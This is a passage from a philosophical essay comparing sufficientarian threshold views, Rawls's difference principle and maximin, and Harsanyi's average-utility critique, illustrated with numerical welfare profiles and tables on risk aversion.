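Shields's shift view locates the line where our reasons for helping someone change. On Timmer's account, either a reason stops applying, as in the earlier example of teaching children to read, or it weakens as the person becomes better off, until a different reason outweighs it. Suppose the weakening reason has a weight of 20 − u for a person at welfare level u, and the other reason always has a weight of 10. They are equal at u = 10, so the line is exact. But if we add the weights, the total is 20.01 for someone at 9.99 and 19.99 for someone at 10.01. A line set where one reason outweighs another isn't arbitrary, but it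 makes no noticeable difference to whom we should help.

Benbaji's weak threshold view has no jump at the line either. In the formula given earlier, with c = 1, an extra unit of welfare has a weight of 21 for someone at 0, 1.02 at 9.99, and 1 at 10.01 and everywhere else above the line. Shields's definition allows this because it requires only a "discontinuity in the rate of change" of the weight of our reasons, which can be a kink without a jump. The view therefore fully avoids the worry about small differences. But it gives almost no special importance to lifting someone from just below the line to just above it, and many people adopt a threshold view because they think that step matters.

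Using several lines divides one large jump into smaller ones. But each line needs its own justification. In the earlier example with two lines, moving one line by a single point changed the choice. If we keep adding lines and making the steps smaller, we end up with prioritarianism.

In a related objection, summarised by Basili and colleagues, Susumu Cato and Hun Chung argue that absolute priority makes the ranking of whole outcomes discontinuous. With the line at 10, (10, 10) is better than (9.99, 1,000), however many nines we add after the decimal point. But (10, 1,000) is better than (10, 10), so the ranking reverses only when the first person reaches exactly 10. Under a continuous rule, the second person's gain would outweigh the first person's loss once that loss became small enough.

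Cato and Chung recommend prospect utilitarianism, which adds up people's utilities using a continuous function of the kind developed to describe how people value gains and losses. They think the best threshold view would have a second line above the sufficiency line, but they prefer prospect utilitarianism because the two-line view is discontinuous at the lower line.

Basili and colleagues reply that continuity is irrelevant if people can be at only a finite number of levels, because every ranking is then mathematically continuous. This answers the formal objection but not the moral one. If the only levels near the line are 9, 10 and 11, a single step from 9 to 10 still takes a person from absolute priority to none. Supporters of leximin can't use the objection, since leximin ranks the profiles in this example the same way.

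### Vague lines and lines chosen by vote

We often don't need an exact line. After the tsunami of 26 December 2004, Timmer observes, many people in the affected countries lacked food, housing and health care by any reasonable standard. He suggests that we could treat borderline cases as below the line, put the burden of proof on anyone who says they are above it, or leave the decision to officials. He also argues that anyone with good reason to distinguish deprivation from an adequate life has, by definition, good reason to accept a threshold.

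This is a good reply to critics who demand an exact number, but it fits some threshold views better than others. If priority is absolute, an official's decision about a borderline case determines whether the person's claim beats the claims of everyone above the line or has no priority. Less depends on the decision if claims from people below the line get only some extra weight.

Hiebert concludes that no line is both principled and precise, but she thinks minimum standards are still useful because they give policymakers measurable targets. Hassoun (2021) argues that existing accounts of the threshold give policymakers far too little guidance, and sketches a way to locate it using the idea of a minimally good life.

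Basili and colleagues instead ask how a group could choose its own line. Each member proposes one, and a voting rule turns the proposals into a decision. They assume that preferences are single-peaked: each person has one favourite line and, among lines on the same side of it, never prefers one further away to one nearer. They prove that simple majority rule is then strategy-proof if the number of voters is odd, so nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their favourite. The rule also treats all voters alike and respects unanimous agreement. The same holds for some rules that require a quorum. If the number of voters is even, the chair can be given a double vote.

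Suppose five people propose lines at 7, 9, 10, 12 and 15. Majority rule selects 10, because three of them want the line at 10 or higher and three want it at 10 or lower. The person who favours 12 gains nothing by proposing 19, since the result would still be 10. If the group averaged the proposals instead, her honest proposal would put the line at 10.6, and proposing 19 would move it to 12. A quorum rule might select the highest line that at least four proposals meet or exceed, which is 9. Basili and colleagues' proof also covers lines that consist of several alternative combinations of capabilities.

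This kind of vote can settle which number a government uses when several are defensible, but it doesn't show that the number matters morally or how much priority people below it should have. If the voter who proposed 10 changes her mind and proposes 9, the majority's line falls to 9, and E no longer wins outright under the headcount view. Strategy-proofness means that voters have no reason to lie about the line they want, but it doesn't make them fair. A well-off majority that wants low taxes can still vote for a low line. Basili and colleagues allow the group to leave the choice to representatives or experts, so someone also has to decide who votes.

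### The cut-off for the least advantaged

Rawls's difference principle needs a cut-off for who belongs to the least advantaged group, even though it doesn't need a level that counts as enough. Rawls suggested including everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, or everyone with less than the average unskilled worker. He admitted that the choice was "to a certain extent ad hoc".

In *Who are the least advantaged?*, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) investigate which cut-offs for the least advantaged group let the difference principle work as Rawls intended, by adding up benefits within the group instead of following its single worst-off member. The most familiar cut-offs, such as a percentage of average or median income, don't let it work this way. Whenever there is inequality, they exclude the best-off people from the group, and if the group includes the worst-off person, this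 is enough to push the principle towards leximin.

We can compare (1, 99, 99) with (2, 3, 4) by using (1.5, 1.8, 1.8) as a step between them, with each person keeping the same place in every list.

1. From (1, 99, 99) to (1.5, 1.8, 1.8). The second and third people are the best off in both profiles, so neither belongs to the least advantaged group. Only the first person does, and she gains, so the change is an improvement.
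2. From (1.5, 1.8, 1.8) to (2, 3, 4). Everyone gains, so this is an improvement too.

If the principle also ranked (1, 99, 99) above (2, 3, 4), its judgements would form a cycle. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove more generally that, with cut-offs of this kind, one option can't be more just than another if its worst-off person has less, as long as the worst-off people belong to the least advantaged group under both options.

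One possible solution is to add up benefits only to a fixed cut-off, such as the minimum for a decent life. With the cut-off at 10, (1, 10, 10) is more just than (2, 9, 9), because its total is 21 rather than 20. But this is the same as minimising the total shortfall from a line at 10, so the difference principle becomes a threshold view and raises all the same questions about where to put the line.

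Tungodden and Vallentyne find it more promising to set the cut-off a fixed distance above the worst-off person. If the distance is 5, the cut-off is 6 for (1, 5, 10) and 7 for (2, 2, 10). Benefits up to those levels total 12 and 11, so the first profile is more just even though its worst-off person has less. But the distance is as hard to justify as a sufficiency line. If it is 2 instead of 5, the totals are 7 and 8, and the second profile is more just. It also seems odd to apply different cut-offs to two options in the same comparison, but when Tungodden and Vallentyne required a shared cut-off, 2 units above the lowest level in either option, the judgements formed a cycle.

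Leximin avoids the problem because it doesn't require defining a group, but the worry about tiny differences still applies. If two people are at 9.99 and 10.01, leximin gives the first absolute priority over the second, just as a threshold view does with the line at 10, and it would do the same if they were at 90.99 and 91.01. Because it has no cut-off, leximin is also open to Sen's objection that a single person's position can determine the outcome for everyone else.

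## How much priority is due below the line, and whether anything matters above it

People who agree to put the line at 10 could still disagree about how much the rest of society should give up to bring others up to it, and about whether the distribution of welfare matters among people who have already reached it. Critics think that threshold views do too much for people below the line and too little for people just above it.

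### Inequality among people who have enough

Paula Casal imagines a hospital that already provides every patient with enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a donation of luxuries, including rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best films, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of them to a few patients. Casal finds this unfair, even though every patient still has enough. Timmer uses the case to introduce the indifference objection, which is that, on threshold views, there is nothing wrong with inequality once everyone has enough.

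Frankfurt's strict negative thesis ranks (10, 1,000) and (500, 500) equally if the line is at 10. Crisp's view maximises the total above the line, so it prefers (10, 1,000), which has the larger total by 10. Shields rejects the negative thesis partly because of what it implies for taxation. Vandamme reports in *Why not More Equality?* that Shields objects that the thesis can't condemn a policy that takes more from the worse off than from the better off when both have enough.

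Defenders of the negative thesis can still oppose many inequalities because of their effects. Robert Huseby thinks people find it harder to be content when many others are much better off, and Axelsen and Nielsen argue that having much less than others can leave a person without enough freedom. Schooling that was good enough to get a job may stop being good enough when other applicants have more. Other reasons are relational, concerning how people stand towards one another. Elizabeth Anderson starts from the ideal of a society of equals and values sufficient capabilities as a means to it, so she can object to wealth that lets some people dominate others. These replies cover much of what worries people about inequality in practice, but not the hospital case, where nobody becomes deprived or dominated because the patient in the next room has better films.

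Larry Temkin's version of the objection concerns discrimination. When two people with plenty apply for a job, it surely matters if the employer rejects one of them because of race. Huseby answers that we can condemn disrespectful practices without valuing equality for its own sake. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, thinks this condemns the act but overlooks the outcome. He imagines a world of two people, at 999 and 1,000, where the first is worse off because someone who is now dead discriminated against her. If we have one more unit to give, Knight thinks she should get it. A defender of the negative thesis could agree and call the unit compensation for a past wrong. Knight also thinks she would have a slightly stronger claim than the other person even without the discrimination, but people who weren't inclined to favour the merely Rich in Crisp's Beverly Hills case probably won't be inclined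 to favour her either.

Crisp suspects that hostility to such inequalities comes from envy. Vandamme replies that a judgement can be correct even if envy prompted it. He adds that people who would gain from leaving these inequalities alone, including most professional philosophers, should distrust their own feeling that having enough is all that matters.

The most effective reply is to give up the negative thesis, as Shields (2017) does in all the sufficiency principles he defends. For example, if a prioritarian principle that sums square roots applies above the line, (500, 500) scores 44.7 and (10, 1,000) scores 34.8, so the more equal profile ranks higher. Vandamme calls Shields agnostic rather than indifferent about inequality above the line, because Shields leaves open which principle applies there. Giving up the negative thesis fully answers the indifference objection, but the threshold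 is then only part of a theory of justice, whereas Frankfurt wanted it to replace equality altogether.

### Taking from the worst off to lift others over the line

Below the line, the headcount view has a more serious problem. It ranks E, (0, 10, 10), above D, (5, 9, 12). Moving from D to E raises the middle person by 1, just enough to reach the line, but lowers the worst-off person by 5. Dale Dorsey, who supports the headcount view, calls such cases upward transfers.

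*The Sufficientarian Alternative* (Zameska 2020) quotes Richard Arneson's version, in which millions of people have lives as bad as those of concentration camp victims. We can raise them to a moderate quality of life, close to the line, but we cannot get any of them to it. Alternatively, we can give one person just below the line the tiny benefit she needs to reach it. The headcount view favours helping the one person.

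Zameska defends a revised rule that first minimises the number of people below the line, then their total shortfall, and then considers welfare above the line. Unlike the headcount view, this rule takes account of how badly off people are. With the line at 10, the headcount view ranks (−10, −10) and (−100, −1,000) equally, but their total shortfalls are 40 and 1,120, so the revised rule ranks the first higher. But total shortfall counts only when the numbers of people below the line are equal, so the revised rule ranks E first and favours the one person in Arneson's case.

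Zameska accepts this because the alternatives seem at least as bad. Benbaji describes a choice between curing one patient and giving 100,000 patients a pleasant day. Zameska points out that we could shorten the day to a minute. With enough patients, prioritarianism and weaker threshold views would favour the pleasant minutes. The revised rule favours the cure because only the cure takes someone over the line.

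But that result depends on the patient recovering completely. Suppose the cure would raise the patient from 0 to 9.9 and each pleasant minute is worth 0.0001. Nobody crosses the line either way, so the revised rule compares shortfalls. The cure removes 9.9 units of shortfall and 100,000 pleasant minutes remove 10, so the rule ranks the minutes above the cure. The case for curing the patient is about as strong as before, which suggests that it rests on the size of the benefit and has little to do with the line. Leximin does even worse, because with only two patients at 0 it ranks a pleasant minute for each, (0.0001, 0.0001), above a complete cure for one, (0, 10).

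A better response to the objection about upward transfers is to give weight to the depth of each person's shortfall from the start. Crisp's view does this, and so do the rules that add up gaps or squared gaps. All of them rank D above E and favor helping Arneson's millions. The objection is a good reason to reject the headcount view and Zameska's revision of it, but not these other threshold views.

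### When bringing everyone to the line costs too much

Knight's own "excessiveness objection" applies to any view that gives shortfalls absolute priority. He grants that there is a line and that it matters, but argues that securing enough for everyone can require more than justice allows. He gives four versions of the objection, with the line at 100.

| What the absolute-priority view neglects | Someone is just short | Everyone has enough |
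|---|---|---|
| Size of benefits | (99, 200) | (100, 100) |
| Number of people | One person at 99, ten at 200 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | "Sinners" at 99, "saints" at 200 | Sinners at 200, saints at 100 |
| Distribution above the line | (99, 200, 200) | (100, 100, 300) |

An absolute-priority view selects the right-hand option every time, and Knight thinks the left-hand option is better every time.

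In the first case, one person gives up 100 units so that another can gain 1. Crisp could reply that 1 unit is trivial and so has no absolute priority. Knight answers that the difference between a trivial benefit and a nontrivial one can be tiny. On Crisp's view, a tiny increase in a benefit's size could therefore raise its weight from almost nothing to more than that of any benefit above the line.

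Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, thinks Crisp and Benbaji go wrong by relying on isolated examples, because small sacrifices add up. Although it seems right that people should give up a chocolate to relieve someone's pain, there will always be another rare disease to treat or unlikely accident to prevent, and each time the rule requires people above the line to give up a little more. Eventually they are left with only enough, so the minimum is also the most anyone can keep. This is a strong objection to absolute priority as a guide to policy, since governments face an endless series of such choices.

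The second case increases the number of losers to ten, each of whom loses 100, and Knight notes that there could just as well be billions. Opponents of adding up benefits, such as Huseby, object that one person's excruciating pain should not be outweighed by many minor disappointments. That objection doesn't apply here, because each of the ten suffers a large loss so that one person can have a small gain.

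Knight also defends adding up small benefits. He imagines an airport replacing its shabbiest terminal, which would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings. Construction would probably cause a few serious injuries, while overhauling the old terminal would cause none. He thinks it would be permissible to build the new one. Many people would refuse to let one known person suffer for the same benefits, and Knight attributes this to a bias towards identified victims. But someone could also think that a small risk to each of many workers is easier to justify than certain harm to one of them, so the example doesn't settle whether small benefits can outweigh a great harm.

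In the third case, the saints work tirelessly at useful jobs. The sinners had the same abilities and opportunities but chose to lounge around or, in the extreme version, burned down their own houses. Knight supposes that the saints deserve 200 and the sinners 90. The absolute-priority view gives the sinners twice as much as the saints, even though the alternative would leave the sinners only 1 unit below the line and still above what they deserve.

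Casal discusses one possible defence, which is that social policy could discourage people from making such bad choices. Knight replies that existing deterrents fail to stop many people, and that stronger ones would restrict liberty or threaten the support that threshold theorists want to guarantee. Anders Herlitz, whom Timmer cites, argues for leaving responsibility aside when designing a social minimum. That seems sensible for a government that can't easily tell bad choices from bad luck, but it doesn't show that the smallest shortfall should override desert completely. This version of the objection still won't persuade anyone who agrees with Rawls that even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a fortunate upbringing.

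The fourth case shows that a second principle above the line doesn't solve every problem. Such a principle applies only when the options tie on shortfalls. Here one person is at 99 under the first option, so the absolute-priority view favors (100, 100, 300), however unequal it is. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rises from about 0.13 to 0.27. The middle person loses 100 units so that the worst-off person can gain 1 and the best-off person can gain 100.

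### Weighing shortfalls against other goals

Knight recommends "weighted sufficientarianism", which treats bringing people to the line as one goal among several. The version that interests him most also values a larger total, better conditions for the worse off, and outcomes that reflect what people are responsible for, and it gives no goal absolute priority.

Whether the weighted view agrees with the absolute one depends on the weights. Suppose each unit above 100 counts once and each unit below it counts 101 times. Then (99, 200) scores 199 × 101 + 100 = 20,199, and (100, 100) scores 200 × 101 = 20,200, so (100, 100) ranks higher, as it does on the absolute view. With any weight below 100, (99, 200) scores higher. In the case with ten people at 200, any weight below 1,000 favours them.

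No choice of weight resolves the other two cases. Both options in the fourth case have 200 units above the line in total, so the option with one more unit below it comes out ahead, however little extra weight that unit has. The same is true of the third case if the two groups are equal in size. Knight therefore also needs his other goals of priority for the worse off above the line, which can favour (99, 200, 200), and a concern for responsibility, which can favour the saints.

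This makes the theory more plausible but harder to specify. A prioritarian has to justify only a function that gives more weight to the worse off. Knight acknowledges that a weighted threshold theorist must also justify a line and a balance between the two, whereas absolute priority requires no such balance. Like Benbaji's weak threshold view, the weighted view leaves the chocolates case unsolved. One remedy, which Crisp considered, is to let the number of beneficiaries matter less the better off they are. If each additional chocolate eater adds sufficiently less than the one before, no number of them will outweigh the pain.

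### Harsanyi's cases against the difference principle

Leximin passes the tests that are a problem for Frankfurt's view. It ranks (500, 500) above (10, 1,000), and it rejects upward transfers because it puts the worst-off person first. But it selects the right-hand option in all four of Knight's cases, because the lowest level in that option is 100 rather than 99. It would make the same choices if the line were at 50 and everyone had enough.

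The economist John Harsanyi made this kind of objection to Rawls long before the debate about thresholds. The first example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) involves two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover completely, and the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though it would do the other patient much more good.

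Whether leximin supports the same choice depends on how we measure the patients' welfare. Suppose we measure it over their whole lives, and that without the drug the cancer patient's life is at 4 and the other patient's is at 5. Treatment would raise the first to 4.5 or the second to 30. Leximin then favours treating the cancer patient, because it ranks (4.5, 5) above (4, 30). But if dying now would leave both patients at 4, the choice is between (4, 4.5) and (4, 30), and leximin favours treating the patient who can recover. With the line at 10, an absolute-priority view that minimises the total shortfall favours treating that patient in both cases. In the first case, the shortfall is 6 if he gets the drug and 10.5 if the cancer patient does.

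Harsanyi's second example is harder for absolute-priority views. Society has some resources left after meeting two people's material needs. It can teach advanced mathematics to one of them, who is exceptionally gifted and passionate about the subject, or train the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie their shoelaces. Suppose the lessons would raise the gifted person from 20 to 60, and the training would raise the disabled person from 5 to 5.1. Leximin favors the training, and so does an absolute-priority view with the line at 10. If having enough means only that material needs are met, both people are above the line and Crisp's view favors the lessons. A weighted view with the line at 10 also favors the lessons, as long as a unit below the line counts less than 400 times as much as one above it.

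In a third example, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve one disabled person's condition, but paying for it would deprive many gifted people of higher education. Harsanyi objects that the difference principle requires the treatment however many students lose out. Arrow gives a similar case, in which costly procedures barely keep people alive and reduce everyone else to poverty. If poverty means falling below the line, a threshold view limits the damage in Arrow's case because the new shortfalls count against the procedures, but it would still let everyone else fall as far as the line.

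According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepted such implications because he thought they followed from Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi replies that we don't use a person as a means when we give a resource to someone who needs it more. If we did, refusing the gifted student to give someone else a trivial benefit would be a worse violation. This is a good reply, since the Kantian principle doesn't by itself determine whose claim to an unowned resource is stronger.

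### Rawls's answer

Rawls responded in a 1974 article that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle". He held that it applies to social institutions, not to how doctors should treat their patients or universities their students. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" and replied that his own examples have nothing to do with scale. A health service must decide whether to prioritise the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, and that decision may affect several hundred thousand people. He asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply to it.

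That question partly misses the point, because Rawls distinguishes the basic structure of society from the decisions people make within it, and this distinction doesn't depend on a number. But the rules for funding hospitals and schools are plausibly part of the basic structure, so the larger versions of Harsanyi's examples still need an answer. Rawls has one, because he identifies the least advantaged by income and wealth, so a rich patient with terminal cancer isn't among them. Knight also cites a later remark in which Rawls suggests that society's other essential expenses limit what it should spend on health, which would rule out the treatment in Arrow's case. These answers protect the difference principle by keeping medical need largely outside it. They don't help defend leximin as a rule for ranking welfare profiles, because it has to count illness like anything else that makes a life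 go badly.

Rawls also replies, as he did to the objection about a billion dollars and a penny, that such cases would not arise in a just society. He argues that requiring principles of justice to hold in every possible world would turn moral philosophy into "the ethics of creation", a study of what an all-powerful being might consider when deciding which world to make. He later added that if a policy would bring the rich a billion dollars and cost the poorest a penny, the government could tax the billion and give the poorest back more than the penny they lost.

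This reply is convincing when the conflict is over money. It is less convincing in Harsanyi's and Arrow's cases, where the worst-off person's condition is expensive to improve and no transfer makes it cheaper. Arrow thought maximin's consequences would be unacceptable wherever they differed from utilitarianism's. Harsanyi agreed, and thought they do differ in some important cases. Health care seems to be one of them.

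### How large a sacrifice each rule permits

The table compares how far each rule lets others fall to give one person a gain of 0.01, with the line at 10. In the first two columns, one person rises from 2 to 2.01 while a million others fall, from 100 in one column and from 9 in the other. In the last column, one person rises from 1,000 to 1,000.01 while a single other person falls from 1,000,000. The absolute-priority view adds up the squares of people's shortfalls below the line and maximises the total above it. The weighted view counts each unit below the line 100 times.

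| Rule | A million people start at 100 | A million people start at 9 | One person starts at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | To any level above 2 | To any level above 2 | To any level above 1,000 |
| Absolute priority | To 10 | Hardly at all | By less than 0.01 |
| Headcount | To 10, as a tie | To any level, as a tie | To 10, as a tie |
| Weighted threshold | By less than 1 unit between them | By less than 0.01 between them | By less than 0.01 |

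Leximin therefore requires a million people to fall from 100 to 3 if this raises one person from 2 to 2.01. The absolute-priority view allows them to fall only to 10, apart from a negligible fraction, because a larger fall would create a million new shortfalls. This matters to the million people, who would have enough to live on instead of being almost as badly off as the person they are helping. But the losses in total welfare are similar. For a gain of 0.01 units, leximin accepts a loss of 97 million and the absolute-priority view accepts 90 million.

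The two rules differ much more when everyone is on the same side of the line. If the million others start at 9, leximin still lets them fall to 3. The absolute-priority view forbids this because each of their squared gaps would grow from 1 to 49, while the worst-off person's would shrink only from 64 to 63.84. If everyone is far above the line, leximin requires one person to fall from 1,000,000 to 1,001 so that another can rise from 1,000 to 1,000.01. The absolute-priority view forbids this too, because it reduces the total by almost 999,000. The headcount view requires neither sacrifice, but it also doesn't count either as a loss, because nobody crosses the line.

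## Whether maximin demands too much caution about risk

Maximin is also a rule for individual choice under uncertainty, where a person picks the option whose worst possible result is best. Someone can accept this rule without ranking welfare profiles by their lowest place, or the reverse. For example, a government could rank outcomes by the position of the worst off and still accept a small risk of a bad outcome for the sake of a likely good one. Rawls brought the two rules together in the original position, where parties who follow maximin each choose as if they would occupy the worst place in society.

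### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for unusual situations. Following the economist William Fellner, he gives three conditions under which it makes sense:

1. The parties have no reliable basis for estimating how likely the possible circumstances are. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it suits people who have none to go on.
2. The best worst outcome, which Rawls calls the guaranteeable level, is quite satisfactory. The parties then have little reason to care about gains above it.
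3. The worst outcomes of all the other options are far below that level, and at the extreme are intolerable.

The conditions don't all have to hold completely. If the third holds fully, Rawls thinks it is enough that the guaranteeable level is reasonably satisfactory and that the parties' knowledge of probabilities is at least partly unreliable. When he compares his principles with unrestricted average utility, he relies mainly on the second and third conditions, to avoid disputes about the nature of probability. The guaranteeable level is the life of the least advantaged under his principles, with equal liberties and an adequate income. The danger under average utility is belonging to a minority whose freedoms the majority restricts for its own benefit.

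### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi first attacked maximin as a rule for everyday decisions. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in the city and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you would have to fly there, and there is a very small chance that the plane will crash. Harsanyi gives no numbers, but we can set the utility of death at 0, the New York job at 40 and the Chicago job at 100.

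| Choice | If the plane crashes | If it lands safely | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Chicago | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the chance of a crash is p, the expected utility of choosing Chicago is 100(1 − p), which is more than 40 whenever p is below 0.6. If the chance is one in a billion, it is 99.9999999. Maximin still requires you to stay in New York, however good the Chicago job is, because it compares only the worst outcome of each choice, 40 in New York and 0 in Chicago. Harsanyi observes that, by the same reasoning, you could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

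The cut-off of 60% comes from giving the poor job a utility of 40, which places it much closer to death than most people would. That may be why accepting a nearly 60% risk of death for a better job looks reckless. If the poor job has a utility of 99.9, you should fly only if the chance of a crash is below one in a thousand. Maximising expected utility is therefore compatible with great caution about death, though not with unlimited caution.

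Harsanyi's general complaint is that maximin violates continuity. If you prefer the Chicago job to the New York job, and the New York job to death, continuity requires that you accept some small enough chance of death for the better job. Maximin allows no such chance, so you would take the Chicago job if a crash were impossible but turn it down if the chance of a crash were one in a trillion. Harsanyi calls it "extremely irrational" to let a decision depend entirely on an unlikely disaster, regardless of how unlikely it is. He grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when following it gives an expected utility equal to, or almost equal to, that of the best option. In the Chicago case, the chance of a crash would have to be close to 60% or higher.

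Rawls agrees that following maximin in all risky choices would be irrational, and he denies ever proposing it. The Chicago case also fails two of his conditions for using maximin, because we can estimate the chance of a crash from past flights, and a tedious, badly paid job is hardly a satisfactory guaranteed minimum. The case refutes maximin as a general rule of choice, but it does not settle how people should choose in the original position.

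### Equal chances and average utility

Harsanyi used much the same thought experiment in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls first published his version. Harsanyi distinguishes personal preferences from moral ones. A wealthy man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he would be only a minor official under socialism is expressing a personal preference. He makes a moral judgement if he chooses between them as though he had an equal chance of taking anyone's place in either system.

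With n people, the chance of taking each place is 1/n, so a society's expected utility for the person choosing is

u₁/n + u₂/n + … + uₙ/n = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

If someone has an equal chance of being any member of a society, their expected utility is the average utility of its members. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore chooses the society with the highest average. Among the five options in the original example, that is A, (3, 9, 40), with an average of 17.3. D comes second with 8.7. Choosing A means accepting a one-in-three chance of having a utility of 3.

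The person choosing must imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi points out that to judge whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, we have to ask how much they like fish, not how much we do. He thinks such comparisons are possible in principle because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If you had another person's biological inheritance and life history, you would presumably have the same utility function.

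Arrow notes that the economist William Vickrey proposed the same model in 1945, in a paper that later writers overlooked because it had little to do with ethics. He also thought the assumption of equal chances was disputable, and it became one of the main points on which Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed.

### Choosing without probabilities

Rawls distinguishes risk, where there is objective evidence about probabilities (such as actuarial tables), from uncertainty, where there is none. He thinks the parties face uncertainty. They know that conditions in their society make democracy possible, but they don't know its traditions or its religious and ethnic make-up. They therefore can't estimate how likely their society is to oppress a minority, or how likely they are to belong to one. Rawls objects to the parties using probabilities at all, though he accepts that if they had to use them in complete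 ignorance, equal ones would be reasonable.

Harsanyi replies that rational people can't avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a free choice between two bets. One pays $100 if a candidate wins an election, and the other pays $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish. If you choose the first, you are acting as if the candidate's chance of winning were at least a half, and if you choose the second, as if it were at most a half. In the same way, following maximin amounts to acting as if the worst result were certain or nearly certain. Harsanyi thinks nothing could justify that estimate when a society has many positions and only one is the worst.

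This argument relies on rules of consistency that many people break. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, discusses an example from Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 51 red balls and 49 white ones, and urn B contains 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer urn A whether the $10 prize is for drawing a red ball or a white one. No single estimate of urn B fits both choices, because preferring A for red implies that B has fewer than 51 red balls, while preferring A for white implies that it has more than 51. Harsanyi could call these people irrational, but the preference for known odds often survives even after they notice the inconsistency. Arrow called the question of whether probabilities can express every uncertainty an "unresolved controversy".

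Even if the parties have no probabilities, it doesn't follow that they should use maximin. Peres describes two other rules for choosing in complete ignorance. Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst results, with a weight of h on the best. Among the five options, it selects A whenever h is above 0.1. Leonard Savage's rule minimises the largest possible regret, which is the gap between what you get and the most you could have had in the same circumstances. If the circumstances are the different places you could end up in, the largest regret is 3 under A and at least 27 under every other option, so this rule also selects A.

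The parties need Rawls's other two conditions to justify considering only the worst position. In this example, the second condition fails if 10 counts as enough, because the parties can guarantee only 6. The first condition therefore supports maximin much less than the second and third do, which fits Rawls's later presentation of the argument.

Peres defends maximin on more practical grounds. It is simple to apply, so it is a natural rule for people to agree on when they have little information and need to cooperate. Many social norms also require people to be especially prudent when they decide on behalf of others. Both points support a cautious rule, but a prudent trustee can still accept a tiny risk for a large benefit.

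### Maximin as the limit of aversion to risk

We can be more precise about how much caution maximin involves. Suppose that someone with an equal chance of each place values a profile by adding up

u^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ)

over the three places, where ρ measures aversion to risk and the logarithm of u replaces the formula when ρ = 1. The table converts each sum into the certain level of welfare that this person would find just as good as the gamble. It leaves out option E, because a level of 0 counts as infinitely bad once ρ reaches 1.

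| Aversion to risk (ρ) | A (3, 9, 40) | B (6, 6, 13) | C (6, 7, 11) | D (5, 9, 12) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 | 8.67 | A |
| 1 | 10.26 | 7.76 | 7.73 | 8.14 | A |
| 2 | 6.39 | 7.31 | 7.49 | 7.61 | D |
| 3 | 4.92 | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.11 | C |
| 10 | 3.39 | 6.28 | 6.61 | 5.65 | C |
| Limit | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | B and C |

As ρ rises, the worst place makes up a growing share of the sum, reaching more than 99.99% for A at ρ = 10. In the limit only the lowest level matters, which is maximin. Arrow gives this result with an equivalent formula and concludes that maximin is an extreme case of maximising average utility.

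People choose C over D once their aversion to risk, ρ, exceeds about 2.4, which is nowhere near the limit. But maximin requires C or B whatever the other numbers are, and only unlimited aversion to risk has that effect. A person with a ρ of 10 would exchange an even chance of 10 or 100 for a certain 10.8, while someone who follows maximin would exchange it for any certain amount above 10.

The rows for ρ = 2 and ρ = 3 give the same rankings as the prioritarian functions in the original example, but for different reasons. A prioritarian thinks a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, while a person in Harsanyi's model is only cautious about their own prospects.

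### Utilities that already contain caution

The table makes sense only if we can measure welfare without looking at gambles and then add an attitude to risk. Vickrey and Harsanyi measure utility through choices between gambles, using John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method. In the Chicago case, we would set death at 0 and the excellent job at 100, then ask you to compare the poor job for certain with a gamble between the excellent job and death. If you would find the two equally good when the chance of the excellent job is 40%, the poor job has a utility of 40. A more cautious person might require a chance of 99.9%, and the poor job would then have a utility of 99.9 for them.

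Utilities measured in this way already reflect a person's caution, so applying a ρ of 2 or 3 to them would count that caution twice. Arrow therefore thinks Rawls was mistaken to claim that the principle of average utility assumes people are neutral towards risk. If the numbers in the profiles came from choices between gambles, only the first row of the table would apply, and Harsanyi's chooser would select A.

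Rawls objected that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance and shouldn't help to define justice. Harsanyi answered that utilities inferred from choices about risk show how much things matter to people. Someone who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000 must attach at least a thousand times as much importance to the $1,000 as to the $5. Someone who would take large personal and financial risks to go to university evidently wants very much to go, and Harsanyi thinks a just society should take that into account.

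Choices between gambles are uncertain evidence of how much the outcomes matter to a person, who might also buy the ticket for the excitement. Arrow had once denied that utilities measured from such choices have any bearing on welfare, because many other scales fit the same choices. He later thought that Vickrey and Harsanyi had given reason to reconsider. If each person really faces an equal chance of ending up in every place, these utilities guide their choice. But they may still be the wrong measure of how well off different people are, and if so, the question from the table of how much caution to add remains open.

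### What the parties are protecting

Rawls denies that his argument requires the parties to be unusually timid or to have a "special psychology". He describes them as trustees for citizens whose basic rights, liberties and opportunities are at stake, and he thinks any responsible trustee would be cautious with interests this important.

Rawls is even willing to express this with a utility function, as long as it is based on the needs of free and equal citizens and not on people's actual preferences. The function would fall steeply below the guaranteeable level and be almost flat above it. For example, losing one's basic liberties might have a utility of 0, the guaranteeable level 99 and the best position in a utilitarian society 100. Parties who maximise expected utility should then reject average utility if the chance of losing their liberties is above 1%.

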